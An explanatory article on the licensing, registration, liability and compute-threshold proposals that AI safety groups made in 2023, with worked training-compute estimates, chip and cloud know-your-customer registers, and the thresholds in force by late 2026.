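# Licensing, registration and compute-threshold proposals made by AI safety groups in 2023

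## Who proposed what in 2023, and the terms needed to follow it

In 2023 a handful of AI safety non-profits asked governments, mainly the United States Congress, to regulate the most capable AI models. They proposed laws covering models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers, and in some versions the owners of AI chips, would have to register. The largest projects would need a licence, and developers would be liable for harm their models caused.

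Many of these proposals followed OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. American law did not require anyone to examine such a model before the public could use it. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) pointed out that the country had only a voluntary framework for assessing AI risk, and that a company following it could identify a risk to society and choose to accept it.

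### Compute, frontier models and open weights

Computers train a model by processing a large body of data and adjusting the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The similar term FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations a chip performs each second. A thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁴ FLOP/s will perform about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP in a hundred days, and ten thousand such chips will perform the same total in ten days. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins, so either both of these runs would exceed it or neither would.

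The Future of Life Institute started from compute for practical reasons. The amount used to train a general-purpose model "largely correlates" with the model's capabilities and the size of the risk. Compute is also easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms, because it can be counted and only a few firms make the specialised chips. Training GPT-4 or Google's PaLM took thousands of those chips and months of time. OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 used, so the institute relied on an outside estimate of about eight times as much as the next largest model and about seventy times as much as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

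Larsen (2023), writing as executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, put the growth in compute for advanced systems at about 4.2 times a year and the price of a large training run at $100 million. At that pace, a fixed compute threshold that covers only the largest model one year will cover many ordinary ones a few years later.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, which might have dangerous abilities. In *Frontier AI regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote that such models "could possess" capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, because these capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A regulator therefore cannot list the dangerous models in advance and needs a cruder way to choose which ones to examine. Training compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it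 before training starts.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and can turn users away. Once the weights are public, nobody can turn users away, and the model's safeguards can be removed by retraining. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that a developer may train a model not to hack, but anybody with the weights can retrain it to hack. Weights can also become public without the developer's consent. In early March 2023 someone leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared on restricted terms, and by mid-April Meta had still not found out who.

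### What a developer may do before the authority has answered

The 2023 proposals refer to registering, certifying and licensing models, sometimes in the same paragraph. The three differ in what a developer may lawfully do before the authority responds.

Under registration, a developer has to submit information about a model, a training run or a chip, but does not need permission to proceed. For example, *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed a confidential government registry. Before training began, developers would enter a model's specifications, the computers they meant to use, the expected date of completion and their safety plans, but they would not have to wait for a reply.

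Certification restricts the developer at a later stage. Under the Future of Life Institute's proposed version, a company could train a high-risk system but could not deploy it until an accredited outside auditor had certified it. The company would first have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks and disclose any that remained. Because the auditor makes the decision, the scheme's weak point is the auditor's independence.

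Under a licensing system, the law forbids an activity until an authority permits it, and the authority can later withdraw that permission. When the regulator can intervene depends on which activity needs the licence. Larsen wanted companies to apply before they could "develop or deploy" a new frontier model, so the regulator could stop a project before the developer had spent its $100 million. A licence for deployment alone applies only once the model exists and someone could steal it.

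Liability rules let a developer train and release a model without prior approval, and a court deals with any harm afterwards. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the developer was careless, but under strict liability the developer pays either way. Joint and several liability lets the injured person recover the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) explains that this appealed to the safety groups because a criminal who misuses a model may have no money, and the victim could then collect from the developer.

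One of the Future of Life Institute's own proposals could be read as either registration or licensing, though licensing is the better reading. The institute wanted governments to make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on "the completion of a comprehensive risk assessment". This would be a licence if somebody had to accept the assessment, but only a demanding form of registration if completing it were enough. The brief does not name anyone who would have to accept it, but it does ask for chips whose built-in software would alert regulators to "unauthorized" training runs, which implies that somebody would have to authorise training.

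### The organisations

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an independent non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from powerful technologies. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2017 it organised the conference that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, an early statement of how people should develop AI.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is easily confused with the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which was a separate and much more political organisation. CAIS mainly does research and public outreach, and is best known for gathering signatures in 2023 for a one-sentence statement on AI risk. In an appeal for money to keep CAIP open, Green-Lowe, a later executive director, described its mission as "to directly convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation".

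Encode Justice described itself in 2023 as a movement of nearly 900 young people worldwide. Now called Encode, it works on state laws such as California's SB 53. The Future Society is a think tank whose main contribution that year concerned the European Union's AI Act, then a draft.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research non-profit in Oxford. It began in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in 2021. It matters here mainly for the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, whose 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and another author, Eric Horvitz, was a scientist at Microsoft. The paper is poor evidence of what those companies wanted because, according to a note in it, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement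 by anyone's employer.

Some AI companies also supported licensing or registration. OpenAI's chief executive asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the senators' September framework, which listed licensing first, "a strong and positive step". Anthropic backed registration of large training runs and mandatory outside testing before release. But the agreement had limits, including on liability. Anthropic warned that holding developers solely responsible for all harms could hinder progress, and wanted the companies that build on a model, and its users, to share responsibility.

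### From the pause letter to the licensing letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to step in if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The letter had over 20,000 signatures by mid-April.

*Policymaking in the Pause* followed on 12 April. FLI addressed it to governments and meant it to be useful whether or not the laboratories stopped. It makes seven recommendations:

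1. Compulsory auditing and certification of certain AI systems by third parties.
2. Regulation of access to computing power.
3. Capable AI agencies at national level.
4. Liability for harm that AI causes.
5. Measures to prevent and trace leaks of AI models.
6. More public funding for technical research on AI safety.
7. Standards for identifying and managing AI-generated content and recommendations.

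The first four contain most of what the safety groups argued for during the rest of the year. For the third, FLI borrowed a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek, under which the agency would decide which systems it covered, for instance by their compute or the number of people they affected. Korinek was later a lead author on *Frontier AI regulation*.

The brief mentions licensing only in relation to existing controls on chip exports. The demand for a domestic licence came in May from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which would have needed one. He told a Senate hearing that he favoured "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and that could revoke those licences.

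In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. It posed 34 questions, on topics including audits and licensing. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) counted over 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organisations. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) supported licensing in its comment, arguing that it would relieve the pressure on companies to race ahead and cut corners (*AI Safety Newsletter #12*). CAIS also proposed training compute as one of the criteria for deciding which systems the rules would cover.

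GovAI researchers Thornton, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, dated 12 June, called for compulsory outside audits before and after deployment, by auditors whom the companies could not simply choose and instruct themselves. They also wanted the government to be able to block the deployment, or pause the training, of a sufficiently harmful model. Under this veto, a developer could go ahead until the government objected, whereas under a licence it would have to wait for consent. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted the same day, explained the company's thinking through its current and planned safety practices.

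In *Frontier AI regulation*, published on 6 July, Anderljung and colleagues argued that regulation needed three things: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. They treated licensing as one possible way to enforce compliance, alongside giving enforcement powers to a supervisory authority. The paper firmly called for registration but not for licensing, although people sometimes cite it as a call for licensing.

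On 8 September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced an outline for a law that included licensing by an independent oversight body, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. Later that month, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed a three-tier scheme to European legislators, with stricter duties for more general models. It suggested using training compute as a proxy for generality until a better measure was found. It counted about 10 providers in the top tier, about 14 in the middle tier (six of them in both) and more than 400 in the lowest.

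In October the American groups backed the senators. In a memorandum to a federal advisory committee on 18 October, Larsen asked for a register of advanced chips, a licence for frontier models and a power to pause dangerous projects in a national security emergency. Six days later the Center for AI Policy endorsed the senators' framework and proposed criteria and liability rules for it. On 25 October Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute published *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), an open letter to congressional leaders supporting a tiered federal licence. The licensing body would refuse deployment of an advanced system unless the developer could show that it was safe and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

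FLI went further in its advice to the governments that met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November. *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (Brakel, 2023) called for compulsory reporting of large training runs, and later for licences for the runs themselves. The licences would be a standing requirement, whereas FLI had called for a voluntary pause a little over seven months earlier.

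The table lists what each group asked for. Licences and certificates share a column because both require a developer to get someone else's approval before going ahead. A dash means that Encode Justice's joint letter, or The Future Society's summary of its blueprint, does not mention the measure. Neither group said it opposed the measures marked this way.

| Group | Compute threshold | Registration or reporting | Licence or certificate | Liability |
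|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | For a national agency to set, possibly by compute | Large training runs | Certificate before deployment (April); licence (October and November) | Strict; also joint and several |
| Center for AI Safety | Yes, as one of several measures | Not in its newsletter | Licence for frontier models | Not in its newsletter |
| Center for AI Policy | Yes, with regular adjustment | Advanced chips | Licence to develop or deploy | Joint and several; strict for the largest harms |
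| Encode Justice | – | – | Tiered federal licence | – |
| The Future Society | Yes, as a stand-in for generality | – | – | – |
| GovAI and its co-authors | Not one of the three things the July paper called necessary | Frontier developers | Licence as one option; outside audits and a government veto | No new rule, though the June comment noted the limits of existing law |

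## Compute thresholds: using training computation to decide which models are covered

A law that requires frontier models to be registered or licensed has to define them by criteria developers can apply before a model exists. Most of the 2023 proposals that gave figures set a threshold for training compute, measured in FLOP, with a test score or parameter count as an alternative trigger. The compute thresholds ranged from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The lowest would have covered a model OpenAI released in 2020, while no known model in 2023 reached 10²⁶.

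### Why the groups chose compute

A language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its developer increases the model's size and training data together, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, explains that a model's performance on specific tasks also improves with compute, but much less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and the ability appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A regulator can therefore use compute to estimate roughly how capable a model will be overall, but not to predict which dangerous abilities it will have.

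Developers can estimate compute in advance because they have to reserve the chips, and an outsider can later check the figure against the cloud provider's bills, which already count chip-hours. Capability tests require a finished model, and their results depend on how the questions are worded and whether the model saw the answers in training. Showing that a model lacks an ability is also much harder than showing that it has one.

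A high compute threshold is also expensive to reach. Sam Altman put the cost of GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million, and researchers have estimated $70 million to $290 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A university or start-up will therefore not cross such a threshold by accident, and a developer that does cross it can afford the paperwork. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, a single site could by then complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month.

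### Estimating a model's training compute

For a language model of the usual design, a short formula gives the training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

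GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ floating-point operations. Falcon 180B, released by a research institute in Abu Dhabi in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

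Meta's reported chip use provides a separate check on the Llama 2 figure. Meta reported about 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, each with a top speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that speed, they would have performed 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The formula's estimate is 43% of that, which is consistent with chips in large training runs commonly working at somewhat less than half their top speed.

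Outsiders cannot use the formula when the developer keeps N and D secret, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the chips used and the length of training. For many other models, it had to infer compute from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. When the group tried this method on Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model whose compute it already knew, it estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. That error would wrongly place the model above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold therefore depends on developers reporting their own figures and on someone being able to check them.

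### Where each group drew its line

In its comment to the NTIA, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) proposed treating a system as "powerful" if it met any one of several criteria, such as 10²³ FLOP of training compute, 80 billion parameters, or a score above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. CAIS described 10²³ FLOP as roughly the compute used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 actually took about three times as much, so the compute threshold was well below what a three-year-old model had used.

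The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) changed its figures several times. Its launch announcement proposed a licence for any model that passed any one of several limits, including 70% on the MMLU benchmark and a trillion tokens of training data (Center for AI Policy, 2023). Readers pointed out that almost every recent open-weight language model had used at least a trillion tokens, and the group dropped that limit. The 70% limit was deliberately set just above Llama 2's score of 68.9%. Larsen reasoned that regulating weaker models would achieve little when anyone could use Llama 2 instead, whereas somebody might build a stronger model into something dangerous. Larsen conceded that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but the definition was meant to set which models the authority could examine, with a safety margin.

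The 70% threshold was already out of date when it was proposed, since one reader counted dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 that scored above it. In a January 2024 interview, CAIP described a higher threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or more than 85% on MMLU.

The Future Society's middle tier covered models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP or scoring 68% to 88% on MMLU, and its top tier covered models above those ranges. No model had reached the top tier's compute threshold in 2023. The Future Society still counted about ten providers in that tier, so it must have relied on something else, such as test scores or the companies' plans.

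The table sets these lines against four models. The GPT-4 figure is Epoch AI's estimate and the others come from the formula.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | CAIS line, 10²³ | CAIP line, 3 × 10²⁴ | The Future Society's tier, by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3 times above | Below | Middle |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8 times above | Below | Middle |
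| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38 times above | 1.3 times above | Middle |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Unpublished | Unpublished | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 210 times above | 7 times above | Middle |

The MMLU limits were meant to catch models more capable than their compute suggested, but a test score is a poor legal boundary. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4, which puts it in The Future Society's middle tier. A reader of CAIP's announcement mentioned a new result of 89% for the same model, obtained by wording the prompts more carefully and correcting errors in the test. That score would move GPT-4 into the top tier without any change to the model. A developer could also stay under a limit by training a model to do badly on the test.

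### How a fixed line ages

Suppose a law sets its line at k times the compute of today's largest model, and the largest model's compute grows g-fold each year. The largest model reaches the line after

t = ln k ÷ ln g years

If training compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year, as CAIP estimates, models will reach a threshold set at five times the compute of the current largest model in ln 5 ÷ ln 4.2 = 1.61 ÷ 1.44 = 1.12 years, or between thirteen and fourteen months. A threshold set at ten times lasts about nineteen months. Doubling the threshold therefore adds less than six months, which is not long compared with the time Congress takes to amend a law.

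A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so the formula predicts that a larger model would cross it 13 months later, in the spring of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model to cross it was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4. The crossing came late because the largest models arrive in jumps, while the formula assumes a smooth curve. Growth had not slowed over the period as a whole, since Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4, which works out at a factor of five a year. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was still only about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4.

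The first model to cross a threshold matters less to a regulator than the models from other developers that follow. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its estimates for 2030 ranged from 61 models in the cautious scenario to 528 in the aggressive one. The projection left out models made by further training an existing one, so a law that counted those as new models would cover more.

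A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as developers find ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, the gain over three years is a factor of 16, so a model trained in 2026 with 6.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP would match one trained in 2023 with 10²⁶. Over time, the threshold covers more models that are no longer exceptional, while the models below it become more capable.

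"Effective compute" is an attempt to deal with the second effect. It multiplies the number of operations by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. The 2026 model in the example would count as 10²⁶ FLOP of 2023-level effective compute. The Center for AI Policy recommended the idea in October 2023, arguing that the capability a model derives from its computations is what matters, and pointed to Anthropic's use of it in its safety policy. But nobody has agreed on how to calculate it. Algorithmic efficiency depends on the measure of performance used, and an improvement that helps with programming may do little for biology.

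Counting efficiency gains as well as raw compute also puts more models above the threshold. If raw compute grows 4.2 times a year and efficiency 2.5 times, effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. Within about eight months, new models would then reach a threshold set at five times the effective compute of today's largest model.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. CAIS took this view and wanted its threshold of 10²³ FLOP adjusted for algorithmic progress. If the aim is to watch the few most advanced projects, whose abilities nobody yet understands, the threshold has to rise. One reader of CAIP's announcement suggested that an agency reset it every year as a percentage of the state of the art. If a threshold halved each year while the compute used to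 train the largest models grew 4.2-fold, the ratio between the two would grow more than eightfold annually. The 2023 proposals tended to mention both aims and leave the choice to an agency.

According to the blogger thezvi's *RTFB* (2024), the second-lowest tier in CAIP's model bill of April 2024 started at 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers in that tier would have to register their training plans, test the model every month, and stop training if it reached 80% on any of a set of benchmarks. Permits began at the next tier up. By 1 September each year, the head of a new agency would review the thresholds for that tier and correct any that were inadequate. *RTFB* points out that this review required the agency to fix thresholds that let too much through, but not to consider whether old ones were still necessary.

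### Objections to compute, and the reply that it is only a first filter

Critics have also argued that training compute is becoming a worse predictor of what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering and does better the longer it runs. The computation used to produce each answer is called inference compute, and a training threshold does not count it. A much smaller version released alongside it, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini and its successors probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

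Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, has a similar effect. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. LawAI, a legal research institute, listed distillation, inference and better algorithms as developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete. Further training after the main run can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Current methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would.

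More compute does not always produce a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI's training methods had fallen behind.

Some dangerous systems need little compute. Researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. A threshold aimed at general-purpose models would not cover such a program, which is why President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

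Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should serve only as a first filter. Under its proposal, a developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the authority and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, took a similar position while California was debating its bill SB 1047. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* quotes him calling the FLOP count "sort of the best thing we have along those lines".

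The reply works well for harmless models that the threshold covers by mistake, as long as the consequences are minor, such as a form and a round of tests. A crude threshold matters much more under a licensing scheme, where a developer above it has to stop and wait. A critic on CAIP's launch thread warned that an agency with thousands of applications would either scrutinise each one and become hated, or turn into a rubber stamp. CAIP's remedy for covering too many models was a fast-track exemption for those that were clearly not dangerous.

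The filter argument is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is obliged to test them. A legislature can let the regulator designate individual models, but the regulator has to find them first. It can also set the threshold low enough to allow for improvements after training, but this brings more models under regulation. Dividing 10²⁶ by 30, the top of the range for such improvements, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is close to CAIP's figure. That lower threshold would have covered Falcon 180B, whereas 10²⁶ covered no model in 2023.

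*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to experts and also consulted the public. Participants generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about what role training compute should play.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, proposed regulating AI developers instead of individual models. Ball had joined the White House science office before the paper came out. Its illustrative wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected only five to ten American firms to be involved in frontier development.

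One argument against compute thresholds is that nobody can say exactly what counts as training compute. When legislators first took up thresholds, the main training run accounted for about 99% of the total. By 2025, industry observers put the later stages of training at 10% to 20%, and many expected that share to grow. Developers also restart failed runs, try techniques that turn out to add nothing, and use models to generate training data for other models. Legislators have to decide whether each of these counts, and their answers can differ between legislatures.

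Laws and proposals already differ on what counts as training compute. The European Union's AI Act includes compute used to generate training data and for fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks), while CAIP's 2024 bill counted only the final training run. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the final run and 2 × 10²⁴ to generate data for it, the model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵ under the European method but not under CAIP's. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected companies to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold, and regulators to waste effort auditing them for it.

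They also argue that many of the dangers are not tied to any single model. A company may fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It may combine hundreds of small models, none of them near the threshold, into one system. It may use a powerful model internally and never release it. Rules that apply to the company can cover all of these cases. They compare this to banking, where products change quickly and regulators supervise the institution, rather than to medicines, where regulators approve each drug.

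They also explain that the law should not simply wait for evidence that a model is dangerous, because a developer regulated only after finding a dangerous ability would have a reason not to look for one.

A spending trigger also has gaps. A company could split its research budget among subsidiaries, although courts can already treat related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier the split would be easy to spot. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the more serious gap underinclusiveness, meaning that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, and they admit that they have no very good answer to it. A developer could spend several times what GPT-4 cost and still be below $1 billion. A spending trigger therefore suits someone who worries mainly about unknown risks at the most advanced companies, but it would not have satisfied CAIS, which was concerned about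 any model past a certain level of ability.

In comments on a draft report by a group of experts advising California, LawAI preferred compute thresholds combined with other measures to thresholds based on the developer. It accepted that any threshold would become obsolete, and concluded that the law should make the number quick and easy to change. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a compromise was a sensible intermediate step. Under this approach, a large training run brings a company under the law, and the duties then apply to the whole company.

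### The thresholds in force in late 2026

Training compute is still the most common way for laws to define a frontier model, according to Third Way, a Washington think tank. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the lowest of the main thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents.

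A presumption is more flexible than a simple cut-off. The provider can argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold without new legislation. This comes close to satisfying the filter argument, since crossing the threshold leads to testing and does not itself forbid anything.

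California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply from 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which makes it the kind of compromise Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the European rules cover more models than any American state law.

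Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries up to about the middle of 2025, and the group could not rule out that another 22 models met the threshold. It had enough information to rate only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Only two models, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the Claude estimate was speculative. Both totals will have grown since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

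The choice between the two numbers is now being debated in Washington. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety cut-off of 10²⁵ FLOP, warning that it could impose costs on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he compared the cut-off with the leading models, which use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest model in March 2023 used about twice the cut-off, and by Sacks's figures the leading models now use a hundred times the cut-off. That implies training compute has grown by a little under three times a year, slower than the 4.2 times a year CAIP assumed. Even at the slower rate, the leading models would use a hundred times a 10²⁶ threshold by early 2029.

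## Registers of chips, training runs and models

Outsiders often cannot work out how much compute was used to train a model, so several of the 2023 proposals called for mandatory reports to an authority on the chips, the training run or the finished model. An early report gives the authority more time to act but less information about what the model can do, because that is not yet known.

### Chips and rented computing

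In April 2023 the Future of Life Institute pointed to a gap in American export controls. A company needed a licence to ship advanced chips to certain countries, but nobody tracked how many chips a buyer accumulated inside the United States. Companies in the restricted countries could also rent computing power from cloud providers instead of buying chips.

The institute wanted governments to monitor computing in data centres. It also wanted know-your-customer checks, which require a seller to find out who the buyer is and what the purchase is for. The checks would apply to every high-volume supplier of high-performance components and to every company that rents out large amounts of cloud computing. The brief did not specify what suppliers would have to ask or whom they would have to tell.

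In October, Larsen proposed a federal register of advanced AI chips that would record their location, owner, use and cluster size. Six days later the Center for AI Policy added that anyone involved in trading such chips should have to report transfers of ownership, so that the government would know who could train powerful models. The best chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and AI companies were buying them by the thousand, so the paperwork would have added little to the cost.

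However, reports of sales would keep only the owner's name up to date. Without selling any chips, an owner can move them to another building, connect them into a larger cluster, or switch them from running models to training them. To track use and cluster size, the register would also need regular reports from owners.

A short calculation shows how many chips matter. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at top speed. Assume that it averages 40% of that during training. Ninety days is 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds, so one chip performs

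10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ = 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a top speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the same kind of arithmetic. At the same 40%, the run needs about 14,300 of them. A single purchase on that scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars and would be easy to spot in a register. It would be harder to spot a developer that bought through a dozen subsidiaries, or one that rented.

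*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) addressed rented computing power. American cloud companies then had no duty to verify a customer's identity before providing advanced AI computing. Under the scheme, a provider would have to check any customer whose total use was approaching a threshold, initially the compute used to train a model such as GPT-4. Providers could calculate a customer's total operations from their own billing records, without looking at the customer's code or data.

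The customer would give the provider proof of incorporation, a list of its directors, and the name, birth date, nationality and home address of anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. It would also explain in general terms what the computing was for. The provider would keep these records and report only high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs would include being on the government's trade blacklist, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than the leading models use. Most of these signs concern foreign adversaries, so an ordinary American company with a reckless project would come to the government's attention only if it asked for an unusual amount of compute.

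Renting chips through the cloud does have one advantage for a regulator, because the provider can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

Egan and Heim borrowed the idea from banking, where it has a mixed record. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers also learned to split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several cloud companies. To catch this, the companies would have to share information about their customers, which American antitrust law may restrict.

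Providers would also struggle to check what a customer was doing. Some sell "confidential" computing, designed so that they cannot see the customer's data. They would still know the type of cluster, how its chips were connected and how long it ran, and these tend to differ between training a model and running one.

A more serious gap is that a developer with its own data centres has no cloud provider to check it. Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might keep similar records of their own computing, which would mean checking themselves, but left this for further research.

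### Finding out what the chips did

In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a Google DeepMind language model. The paper sets out a way for inspectors to establish how someone had used a set of chips. The Future of Life Institute cited it the next month when calling for chips that alert regulators to unauthorised training. Shavit did not think automatic alerts would be enough, because a determined owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features. Doing so usually requires damaging the chip in ways that an inspector would notice.

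The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, firmware (the basic software built into a chip) briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy. The firmware also calculates a hash, a short code that in practice only that copy could produce, and saves it where the owner cannot alter it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
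3. Governments track the ownership of every specialised AI chip from the few companies that make them. Inspectors choose a random sample of an owner's chips, check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
4. The developer has to show that its transcript would have produced the weights behind each hash. The inspectors can then compare the run with the rules, for example on total compute or on the kind of data used.

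The number of chips to inspect depends on how much of the owner's stock took part in the run. If a randomly chosen chip has a probability q of holding evidence, inspectors who want to catch the run with probability p must check n chips, where

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

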